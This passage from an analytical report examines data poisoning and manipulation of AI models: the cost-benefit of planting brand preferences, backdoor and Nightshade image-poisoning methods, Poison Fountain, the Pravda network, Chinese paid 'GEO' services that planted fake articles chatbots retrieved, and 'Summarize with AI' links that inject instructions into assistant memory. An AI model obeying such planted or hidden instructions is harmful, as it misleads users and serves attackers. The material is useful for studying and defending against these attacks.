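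But planted pages work only if the chatbot searches the web. Parikh gave one assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, access to web search and asked for its pick in all 42 categories. It answered from memory every time. The test used short questions and only one assistant, and a shopper who asks for current prices would probably trigger a search. Still, poisoning has an advantage over planted pages when chatbots answer from memory.

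**Fraud.** Criminals who steal bank passwords or run fake shops already know how to get paid, but they earn less than people imagine. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Fake antivirus warnings, one of the better schemes, brought in about $97 million worldwide. With stolen passwords, the hard part is getting the money out, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice.

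Data poisoning would add months of delay without solving any of these problems. A thief who has too few money mules can't use more bank passwords, whether they come from a fake website or a poisoned agent.

### Changing one term at a time

The first row of the table repeats the starting assumptions of the brand example, and each of the other rows changes only what it lists. "Fixed share" means the poison has to grow with the training data, and "fixed amount" means 520,000 tokens are always enough.

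| Change | Expected gain | Value if a fixed share is needed | Value if a fixed amount is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23,000 | −$587,000 | −$90,000 |
| Commercial chats reach the 2030 forecast | $188,000 | −$422,000 | +$75,000 |
| Agents complete every purchase | $317,000 | −$293,000 | +$204,000 |
| Both of the above | $2.6 million | +$2.0 million | +$2.5 million |
| Posting costs a tenth of a cent | $23,000 | −$137,000 | −$88,000 |
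| Filters remove nine in ten of the comments that now survive | $23,000 | −$5.1 million | −$113,000 |

**More users asking for buying advice.** Digiday reports a forecast that commercial chats on ChatGPT will grow from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030. With about eight times as many chats, an attacker would gain about eight times as much for the same planting cost. This growth alone makes the attack profitable if a fixed amount of poison is enough. If the poison must be a fixed share of the training data, the attack still loses money, and it would lose more if developers also collected more text.

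OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ChatGPT's advertising had reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. These ads put a market price on a company's presence in a chat, so a marketing department can see what a free mention would be worth. But they also let companies buy a mention legally, and few legitimate companies would pay more for an illicit one. Advertising therefore probably does more to encourage poisoning by sellers who can't buy ads than by those who can.

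**Agents that spend money.** When a chatbot only gives advice, most people who read it buy nothing. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, a paid ChatGPT visit brought in $0.89 on average and 0.37% of visits led to a purchase, so the average order was about $240. An agent that does the shopping turns a changed choice directly into a sale. If the seller keeps 10% of the price, each changed choice is worth $24, which raises the value in the table. This row assumes that agents make all 106,000 purchases, which is far from true today, to show how much the gain depends on whether a person makes the final decision.

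Coding agents raise the payoff in a different way. A poisoned agent might leave a weakness in the software it writes, and the attacker could then break into every company that installed the software. To profit, the attacker would still have to find those companies and get money out of them, so Herley's point about access applies here too.

Cheaper AI-written text would save an attacker little, because writing the comments is already a small part of the cost. Fifty million comments come to 2.5 billion tokens, which cost $1,000 to write at an assumed price of 40 cents per million tokens, compared with $500,000 to post. AI would help the attacker more by signing up for accounts, getting past websites' bot checks and posting the comments. If the attack needs a fixed share of the training data, cutting the cost of posting by 90% saves $450,000, but the attack still loses money. AI could also reduce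 the $10,000 for labour and testing, which is nearly the whole cost of a backdoor.

Cheaper AI also lowers the cost of other crimes. Carlini and colleagues had AI models search half a million e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. The models found over 600 with more than 95% precision, while an older tool found slightly more than 300 with just under 70% precision. The older tool cost $1.50 to run and the AI models cost $60 to $100. A thief could use the same method to pick the best blackmail material from a stolen mailbox, and would be paid within days. So although cheaper AI makes poisoning more attractive, criminals may still prefer the alternatives.

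### Defence becomes worth more too

A developer with a billion dollars of advertising revenue loses money if companies can get into its chatbot's answers without paying. This gives it a stronger reason to keep planted text out than it had before the chatbot carried advertisements. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. This would probably make a campaign of 50 million comments easy to spot, but one of 6,300 would be much harder to detect.

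Per-comment costs also work better against large attacks. If websites required accounts, and this raised the cost of posting a comment from one cent to ten, the brand attack would cost $5 million to post, while the 250-document backdoor would go from $63 to $630. Herley recommends such small charges against attacks that rely on volume, because those attacks are profitable only while an extra attempt costs almost nothing. Against a backdoor, developers would do better to lower *s*, for example by using AI to rewrite web pages, which removed most trigger phrases in Graf and colleagues' tests.

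The penalty also depends on the attack. Comments that praise Citroën have to name the brand, so they cast suspicion on whoever profits from selling Citroëns. That makes the attack riskier for Citroën, though a rival could also plant the comments to get the company into trouble. A gibberish backdoor doesn't reveal who stands to gain.

Developers may not spend enough on preventing poisoning. When a chatbot recommends a worse car, the buyer bears most of the loss and may never find out. In 2005, Schneier made the same complaint about companies that lost their customers' data. Advertising gives developers a reason to stop poisoning that threatens their own income, but no reason to protect users from poisoning that doesn't hurt advertisers, such as a false claim about a medicine.

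### Why smaller models may be the first targets

Criminals have mostly ignored obscure software because the lower cost of attacking it doesn't make up for the smaller number of victims. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to change this by making it cheap to find flaws in programs with few users. The case for attacking small targets may be stronger for poisoning, because smaller models can cost less to poison.

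A specialised model might learn from 100 billion tokens. If the brand attack needs a fixed 0.001% share of the training data, the attacker needs 1 million tokens, or 20,000 comments. About 500,000 comments would have to be posted for that many to reach the final data, which would cost $5,000, a hundredth of the cost for the large model. Smaller models also kept more of a planted preference after post-training in Graf and colleagues' experiments, so *s* would be higher. If the attack instead needs a fixed amount of poisoned data, both models cost the same to attack, and an attacker would prefer the one with a billion users.

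Fewer users also mean fewer changed answers, so the attack pays only if each changed answer is worth more. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that criminals who pick individual targets need value that is visible and concentrated in a few places. Most people's computers don't meet these conditions. A model that helps hospitals choose equipment, or one that a few banks use to write software, might meet them, because outsiders can often learn who the customers are and one changed purchase could be worth thousands of dollars.

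Graf and colleagues point to two other groups at risk. Models for languages with little text online are more exposed because an attacker can supply a larger share of the available text with less effort. Developers who publish their data sources and filters, as the makers of OLMo do, let attackers test material against the real filters before posting it. That openness made most of these experiments possible, and developers who keep their filters secret haven't shown that they are any safer.

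Many small developers train a finished open model further on their own documents instead of pre-training one, so a poisoned comment on a public website reaches them only through the original model. An attacker would have to get bad documents into the small developer's own collection, which may be much less public but also much less carefully checked. A few hundred could matter there, as the experiment with 40 false facts suggests, and the attacker would not have to wait for the next large model.

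## Who poisons AI data for reasons other than profit?

Pranksters, protesters and governments don't have to earn back what they spend on poisoning a chatbot, as a shoe company does, so they may go ahead with attacks that would lose a criminal money. They still have to get their material into a model, though, and hardly any public cases show that anyone has.

### Tay and the rabies story

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter. Users of message boards such as 4chan encouraged one another to make it say outrageous things. Within about 16 hours it was posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a "coordinated attack" by some of its users.

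Many of Tay's worst posts came from a feature that made it repeat whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated, which suggests that it did learn something. Hershkovitz may be right to present Tay as an example of how quickly conversations with users can redirect a model's behaviour, but Microsoft never published how Tay learned, so we don't know whether the pranksters changed a trained model or only added to the phrases it could draw on.

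Developers now usually collect conversations and train on them later, if at all. A joke planted in the training data would take months to appear in a chatbot's answers, and the joker might have lost interest by then. Jokers, like the website vandals of the 1990s, need a quick and visible result, which they can get from a chatbot that looks things up.

The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison. Its members post invented news, such as the claim that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the group aims to show how readily AI models present false information as fact. The group's favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Members mourned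 him in dozens of posts, and one complained that Google's AI was tactless to call his supposed death satire.

In June 2026 Search Assist, the AI summary that appears with DuckDuckGo's search results, repeated a version of the story in which Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. In the Reddit version, Vance had bitten him after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., recommended it as a source of superpowers.

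AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story, but the model probably hadn't learned it. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. RTVI reported in *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* that one source this time was a fake local news site that generates its articles with AI and had used screenshots from the Reddit group. The other was an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which mentioned neither politician.

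The timing also makes it very unlikely that the error came from training, because the AI Incident Database's *Search engines* page dates the incident to 25 June, only 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". RTVI reports that the AI in the Brave browser made a similar error.

The posts may still end up in training data. According to Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*, Reddit agreed in February 2024 to let Google train its models on users' posts, and OpenAI has a similar deal. But a company that licenses posts presumably knows which group each one came from, and could easily exclude one named r/poisonai. Nobody has shown that r/poisonai changed a trained model. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action because the group is "clearly satire".

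### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in early January 2026, want to do lasting damage to AI systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The founders say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that such systems threaten the human species. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the technology had already spread too far for regulation to stop it, which left only "weapons". That member is the only source for the claim that the founders work for major American AI companies.

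Website owners who join the project direct AI crawlers to a service that writes a new piece of faulty text or code for each visit. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the code passed a public filter for programming data. The text did less well. They ran it through the filters behind three open datasets, alongside pages that Common Crawl had collected and nobody had filtered yet:

| Dataset whose filters they used | Poison Fountain text that passed | Ordinary crawled pages that passed |
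|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the first two rows, the poison looks better than ordinary pages largely because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English, the language these datasets keep. The errors made no difference. Most of the rejected text failed a style rule that rejects genuine technical manuals even more often.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved only 14 documents from the service. It saved none from the one independent website that Zhang and colleagues checked among those running the service. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch. If the 14 documents were as long as the ones Souly and colleagues planted, they would total about 23,500 tokens, or roughly two billionths of a 10-trillion-token training set.

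The project relies on the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. One commenter in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked how that finding could apply. The 250 documents all taught a model the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's mistakes are different every time and have no trigger. They seem closer to the general damage that Halder and colleagues studied, which depends on the poison's share of the data. Poisoning even 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens would take about 60,000 documents as long as those 250.

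Other commenters said that the large AI companies employ teams to test which data improves a model, and can go back to an earlier copy of a dataset if a new batch does harm. Some expected the companies to use the poison to improve their filters. A defender of the project replied that nobody can block the material by matching known text, because it is always new.

Another commenter posted a sample to show how hard the errors are to spot. The program calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371, and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. A reader might miss both mistakes, but anyone who ran the program would notice at once, because it stops when it tries to take the arcsine of a number greater than 1, which has no answer. A developer could catch errors like this by running code before training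 on it. Errors that produce a wrong result without stopping the program would be harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, and nobody else has reported that it damaged one. The movement behind it is small. In 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, the team identified 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, not counting most posts about Nightshade. In the community devoted to Poison Fountain, the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts, so the project depends heavily on one person's willingness to keep running the service.

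### Pictures that mislead a model

Nightshade has reached far more people. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but any one word appears in only a small fraction of the captions. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) examined 600 million captioned pictures in the dataset LAION-Aesthetic. More than 92% of the nouns they looked at appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, and even "dog" appeared with only 0.1%. Someone who wants to spoil how a model draws cars therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of cars in the dataset.

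The team first tried mislabelling pictures, such as giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. This worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a person or a filter could easily spot them. Nightshade starts with a picture that matches its caption and changes the pixels slightly. People still see a car, but the software that converts pictures into numbers for the model produces numbers more like those for a cow. A model that trains on enough of these pictures draws a cow when someone asks for a car. With Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in its series, the attack had a high chance of success with only 50 pictures.

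The effect also spread to related words. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" affected "dragon" and the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, so users could not avoid it by rephrasing their request. After about 250 attacks on different words, the model could no longer produce a meaningful picture of anything.

Shan and colleagues ran these attacks on their own copies of the models. The attacks need few poisoned pictures partly because companies often update an existing model with new pictures instead of training a new one from scratch. In an update of 100,000 pictures, a word with a share of 0.04% would appear with only 40 pictures, fewer than the 50 poisoned ones. If the model trained on all 600 million pictures, the same word would appear with 240,000, and 50 poisoned ones would be a tiny minority.

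Nightshade can push developers towards buying licences only if cleaning the pictures is expensive, and later research suggests it may be cheap. LightShed, a cleaning tool, is a neural network that learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the pattern that a protection tool has added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed flags a picture when it finds such a pattern, then subtracts the pattern to recover something close to the original. This works on several protection tools, including Nightshade-like ones, because the patterns they add are more regular than the pictures themselves. A developer could train such a network once, then run it on millions of pictures at little cost for each. The same paper explores less regular patterns, which would be harder to recognise.

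Developers can also make the model less sensitive to such changes. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) proposes a more robust version of the software that converts pictures into numbers. To test it against Nightshade, the researchers further trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures and varied the share of poisoned ones.

Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, reports a study which concluded that protection tools give artists a false sense of security, because enlarging or shrinking a picture can undo the protection. The study was about people who copy one artist's style, which Glaze, another tool from the Chicago team, was meant to prevent. Nightshade instead targets the model that everyone uses. But one of the study's arguments applies to both tools. An artist has to choose a tool before posting a picture, while a copier can wait until someone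 finds a way round it.

Nightshade also has a drawback for artists. According to MediaNama, its changes are more visible in pictures with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. There is no public record of Nightshade affecting a commercial image generator, although a company that found such an effect would have little reason to announce it.

### Decoys for companies that copy

Technology companies have also planted false data to protect their own work. In late 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Google's engineers chose about 100 nonsense search terms and made Google return an unrelated page for each. They then searched for the terms on computers with Microsoft's browser and toolbar, which reported users' clicks to Microsoft. Within weeks Bing showed the same pages for at least seven of the terms.

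Google's test of Bing is one of the few cases without a profit motive where planted data demonstrably changed what a system had learned. But Google wanted to prove copying, not make Bing worse, and real users were unlikely to search for the terms it used. Microsoft replied that clicks were only one of many signals it used, and that Google had set up an artificial test.

Rivals can copy a chatbot by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copier looks like any other customer, so a developer who wants to spoil the copy can't just give wrong answers and needs a decoy that paying users won't notice. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, became public by accident. Programmers who read it reported a setting that could add descriptions of non-existent tools to the data that passes between the program and the model. Anyone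 who recorded that data to train a copy would also record the false descriptions. Readers can't tell from the code whether any rival trained on them, or whether a copied model got worse as a result.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. Few people visit them. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that researches disinformation, suggested that the sites might be meant for AI crawlers instead, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Hershkovitz adds that the network's material has appeared in several language editions of Wikipedia, where crawlers and search systems could pick it up.

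In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About 33% of the answers repeated the false story. People often quote this figure loosely. For example, the disinformation researcher Mateusz Łabuz says in Forsal.pl's article that chatbots repeated as much as 33% of the network's narratives, but the figure is a share of answers, and the company chose the stories it asked about. Some of NewsGuard's questions also imitated a user trying to get false material out of the chatbot.

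Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that August. They asked four popular chatbots about the network's claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's websites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references came mostly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The team concluded that the chatbots used the network's websites because they lacked better sources, and found little sign of successful grooming.

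The two studies used different questions and different chatbots, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what ordinary users see. Neither study shows that the network changed a trained model. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests the chatbots were retrieving those articles.

A year of the network's articles would make up roughly 0.018% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens before filtering. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, which is 1.8 billion tokens if each article averages 500. Filters would remove most of this. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments got through. If the network's pages passed at the same rate, its share would fall to about 0.0013%. That is close to the lowest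 poison rate at which Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference, with little lasting effect.

The network's real influence through training is probably smaller still. Its articles cover many subjects, while Graf and colleagues concentrated all their poison on one. Developers also remove near-duplicates, and much of the network's output is the same story on many sites.

A state could easily afford the half a million dollars that makes poisoning a bad investment for a carmaker. But if Alyukov and colleagues are right, it has the cheaper option of publishing on an obscure question that nobody else has written about and waiting for chatbots to find the page. The remedy is also cheap, since a few accurate articles on the same question would give chatbots better sources.

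### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. According to online rumours, the interference had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this a serious exaggeration and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

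Press reports said the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated computing power. An anonymous account claiming to speak for colleagues alleged that the intern had altered shared training software, stopped other people's experiments, and attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. The company has published few technical details.

If the account is accurate, the intern sabotaged the training process and perhaps never touched the data, which is data poisoning only in the broadest sense. Still, the developer confirmed interference with a model in training, whereas no developer has confirmed such interference by Poison Fountain or the Pravda network.

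Insiders don't have to get past crawlers and filters, so the chance that their poisoned data ends up in the training set can be close to 100%. They can also see whether an attack is working. But a company can trace the damage to a short list of people with access, so an insider risks losing their career and being sued. That should deter most people seeking a profit, but it may not deter someone who is angry enough.

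### Is poisoning a legitimate form of protest?

An article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026), presents data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and sabotage. It compares poisoners with Rosa Parks, whose refusal to move to the back of an Alabama bus led to a 13-month boycott, and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Thomson, an Australian media researcher, had earlier compared poisoning with the make-up patterns that artists designed to confuse facial recognition cameras. He saw both as ways for people to defend themselves against technology that intrudes on their rights.

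Artists have the strongest case for poisoning. Developers can ignore opt-out lists, so an artist who objects has few other options. Even some supporters of AI seem to accept this. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in pro-AI Reddit communities that criticised poisoning and similar tools. Six questioned whether the tools work, two said that artists were free to use them, and none opposed their use in principle.

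The comparison with Rosa Parks is weaker. She broke the law openly, and the police arrested her. Many philosophers, following John Rawls, think openness and a willingness to accept punishment distinguish civil disobedience from ordinary lawbreaking. The member of Poison Fountain who spoke to the press stayed anonymous. An artist who posts an altered picture usually breaks no law, so altering the picture is more like locking a door than committing civil disobedience.

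The comparison with the hotel workers is better, but it also counts against the poisoners, because the guests end up with salt in their coffee. The guests taste the salt immediately, and someone who asks for a car and gets a cow also knows that something is wrong. But a programmer who gets code with a plausible mistake in it may not find out until the program fails, and the people who depend on that program never chose to use AI. The greatest concern in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* is AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets and go through fewer checks.

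How much this harm matters to someone depends on what they think AI will do. On Hacker News, one commenter objected that poisoners only make models "unstable and unsafe", and another replied that the sooner people lose trust in the models, the better. A third argued that every month AI gets worse gives people another month to stop it. If AI threatens the human species, as Poison Fountain's founders believe, then delaying it is worth some faulty programs, but someone who doesn't share that belief sees no such benefit.

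Critics also doubt that poisoning would help the people it is meant to help. Wilkowski finds it hard to call such attacks resistance to the exploitation of creative work. He argues that artists lose work because AI tools keep improving, so tricking one system until its owner fixes it changes nothing for them. Only an attack that made AI useless for some important purpose would help them, and it would most likely target training data. But the damage from such an attack might not fall on the companies that protesters have in mind. The largest developers can afford to check their data and probably have copies of older, cleaner web text, while universities and small companies that rely on public datasets have fewer defences. Another commenter on Hacker News suspected that poisoning would only strengthen the leading companies.

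It also matters whether the target can end the protest by giving way. The Alabama boycott ended when segregation on public transport became unconstitutional. AI companies could satisfy the artists who use Nightshade, but Poison Fountain's founders want companies to abandon AI altogether. Even if the project stopped tomorrow, developers could still train years later on the documents that crawlers have already archived.

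## Are businesses already paying to change what chatbots say?

Businesses already pay to change what chatbots say. Most of the documented cases are retrieval manipulation, and a few are memory manipulation. Sellers call the trade generative engine optimisation (GEO), a name that covers both honest and dishonest ways of making AI answers mention or favour a client. The best evidence comes from China, where the state broadcaster, CCTV, investigated the trade for its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026.

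### An invented wristband

CCTV's reporters watched an insider from the trade promote a made-up health wristband, the Apollo-9, according to *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, CCTV's text as republished by the news site Huanqiu. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from an online shop and entered details of the wristband, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten articles, with invented customer feedback and a rating that made the wristband the best in its industry.

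The program then posted two of the articles to accounts the insider had ready. Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. It repeated the absurd claims and said the wristband suited older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was an article posted that morning. The insider went on to publish 11 articles over three days, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. When the insider asked for a good health wristband without naming a brand, two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

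No developer trains and releases a new model in two hours or even three days, so the chatbots must have looked the articles up. Press coverage often blurred the difference between looking up articles and training on them. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) supports its warnings about generative engine optimization (GEO) with the finding that 250 documents can corrupt a model, but Souly and colleagues got that result by adding documents to pre-training data to create a backdoor that made models output gibberish.

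Asking about the Apollo-9 by name was an easy test, because the chatbot had no other source on the wristband to look up. Getting it recommended ahead of real wristbands is a stronger result. But CCTV did not say how many chatbots the insider tried, or how many times, and TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* points out that CCTV did not name the two chatbots that were fooled. A client would have much more reason to pay for a method that fooled two chatbots out of two than for one that fooled two out of twenty.

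### What it costs and who buys it

Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026) summarises a test of its own that The Paper, a Shanghai news site, published the day before the broadcast. A reporter gave a GEO company the details of an invented cosmetic clinic, some AI-made pictures and 100 yuan, about $14. Half a day later, the clinic topped a leading chatbot's list of reliable cosmetic clinics in one district of the city of Wuxi, with the claim that it had been in business since 2004. The reporter then posed as a heart supplement company that had closed down. Less than four hours after payment, a chatbot ranked this company above well-known brands such as Swisse.

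Few web pages compare the cosmetic clinics of a single district, so a handful of planted pages can dominate a chatbot's answer. People looking for a clinic do ask such questions, so the answer to a narrow question can be both easy to influence and valuable to a business.

GEO companies openly sell subscriptions on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, according to the China Media Project (2026), a group that studies Chinese media. Caixin Global found a more expensive service for companies listed on the stock exchange. Before a company announces its results, its managers, public relations firm and GEO provider meet to agree on what investors should hear. The provider then predicts investors' questions, checks how chatbots currently answer them, and plants articles containing the agreed message.

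| What the client buys | Price in yuan (about 7 to the dollar) |
|---|---|
| One article on a website that chatbots consult | A few tens |
| A single trial, as in The Paper's test | 100 |
| A month's service for a small business | About 1,000 |
| A three-month subscription from a shopping site | 3,600 to 32,800 |
| Answers about a listed company's results | 20,000 to 30,000 a month, or about 50,000 a quarter |

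At 50 yuan each, the 11 articles about the wristband would have cost about $80 to place, compared with the $510,000 estimated earlier for planting a brand preference through training data. But the head of one GEO company told CCTV that chatbots change every week, so the company has to keep publishing new articles to hold a client's position in their answers.

In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an official of a digital industry association says the most eager buyers are small and new brands, which can't afford to advertise on large platforms and which chatbots seldom mention unless they pay. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices, household gadgets and cosmetics are also eager, because they have high margins and their industries have few agreed standards. By the earlier formula, each changed answer is worth more to these makers than to a shoe company.

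The company with the weekly articles said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put any client among the top three on any platform, but it can't do that for four clients in the same business. The providers Caixin Global reported on guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about a company's results will see the tailored version. Providers can't see other people's chats, so that figure can only come from questions they put to chatbots themselves.

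Estimates of the trade's size differ widely. Analysys, a Chinese research firm, put it at 250 million yuan in its *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* quotes another research firm, iiMedia, whose figure for 2025 is 140 times as large. Chen Guici (2026) gives two more estimates in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链*.

| Who made the estimate | Market size in yuan | Forecast in yuan |
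|---|---|---|
| Analysys | 250 million (2025) | 3 billion in 2026, 9 billion in 2027 |
| iiMedia | 34.9 billion (2025) | 94.2 billion in 2026, 633.8 billion in 2030 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Over 4.2 billion (2024) | None given |
| Frost & Sullivan | None given | Over 18 billion in 2026 |

A rough calculation supports the lowest figure, at least for small clients. One provider in Jiangsu province told The Paper that it signs 20 to 30 brands a day. If it signs 25 clients a day on 250 working days a year, and each pays 1,000 yuan, it would earn 6.25 million yuan a year. It would take 40 such companies to reach Analysys's total for 2025 and about 5,600 to reach iiMedia's. The research firms probably count different things, and iiMedia may include a lot of ordinary marketing. None of the estimates separates honest work from deception.

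### Tests and accidents outside China

GEO is a business elsewhere too. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a booming industry in which brands place fake posts on the websites that AI tools cite most. It also reports Cornell University research which found that agents that search the web before answering cited sites with user-written content, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, in roughly half of all queries. Such sites supplied nearly a quarter of all citations.

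Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, tested what happens when planted stories contradict a brand's own account. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* explains that the company invented a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei, spread conflicting stories about it, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Xarumei's own website denied the stories, yet almost every platform repeated some of them. Roger Montti, a search marketing writer, argued that Ahrefs had misread the significance of its results. A real company usually has years of news coverage and customer reviews for a chatbot to weigh against a planted story, and Xarumei had none, so the result applies best to new or little-known businesses, which a false story would also hurt most.

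Some false chatbot answers come from claims that nobody deliberately planted. Search Engine Journal reported that AI search tools described a September 2025 "Perspectives" update to Google's rankings that never took place. Lily Ray, a search specialist, suspects that one AI-written article made it up and other automated sites copied it. When she questioned the model further, its answers seemed to reflect that the update was not real, which suggests that the error came from the pages it had looked up rather than from its training. A false claim's appearance on many sites therefore does not prove that anyone paid for it.

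### Paying to smear a rival

Li, whose company runs the Liqing software, told CCTV's reporters that GEO companies also work against their clients' competitors. Li admitted that planting false material was wrong, but said every business liked it and hoped to be the only one doing it. Li said a company could damage a rival's position if it couldn't improve its own. Li's example was phone makers, who compete for five places in a chatbot's answer, or ten at most. Each might spend over 100 million yuan a year on advertising, so spending a few million more to damage a competitor's reputation would add little to its budget.

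Caixin Global reports similar practices in the stock market, where companies pay to bury bad coverage and to plant damaging claims about competitors. Both accounts come from people in the trade, and no client or victim is named in either. Li was describing what could be done for a customer and had an interest in making it sound normal.

There is also an economic reason to expect more praise than smears. A phone maker that pays for praise gets the whole benefit, but if it pays to get a rival removed from a chatbot's list of five phones, any other phone maker may take the open place. Smears are most profitable when only two companies are competing, for example for a single contract.

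The smears that Chinese police have documented were made for other reasons. In March 2026 Shanghai police announced a case against two people, Liang and Guo, who had published articles claiming that several carmakers' sales were falling. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), they ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, and used AI to rewrite over 100 articles in five minutes. They published about 700,000 pieces, which attracted 80 million views and earned them just over 80,000 yuan. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) lists Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the targets and illegal business operations as the charge.

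Liang and Guo earned about 0.11 yuan an article, or one yuan for every thousand views. Their money came from views, and no report of the case mentions a rival who paid them or a chatbot that repeated their claims. Websites charge GEO clients tens of yuan to carry one article, hundreds of times what Liang and Guo earned. Most of their accounts probably had too little influence on chatbots to be worth that price, but anyone with similar software and more influential accounts would have a good reason to sell to GEO clients instead.

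Later cases follow the same pattern. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) covers 14 cases that police published in August. Carmakers were a major target, and most offenders received administrative penalties. In October, police in Chongqing published three cases involving the carmaker Seres. Hangzhou Net's *官方通报！22人造谣赛力斯被公安查处* (2026) reports that one offender used AI to mass-produce articles claiming that a car using the company's driving software had hit a guardrail and that the company had blamed the driver. Police across the country had penalised 22 people for such attacks on Seres. Police said the offenders in the three cases wanted followers or were angry. Investigators would need a contract or a payment record to connect a competitor to a smear, so the absence of paid smears from these lists is only weak evidence that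 they are rare.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Businesses have also taken up memory manipulation, using the "Summarize with AI" buttons described in the first section. Microsoft searched 60 days of e-mail traffic for links with hidden instructions of this kind and found over 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The real number of companies is probably higher, because the search would have missed buttons on websites whose links nobody e-mailed.

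All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions for the assistant to remember a website as a trusted source, while the most aggressive insert a whole sales pitch with a list of product features. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools advertised as a way to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

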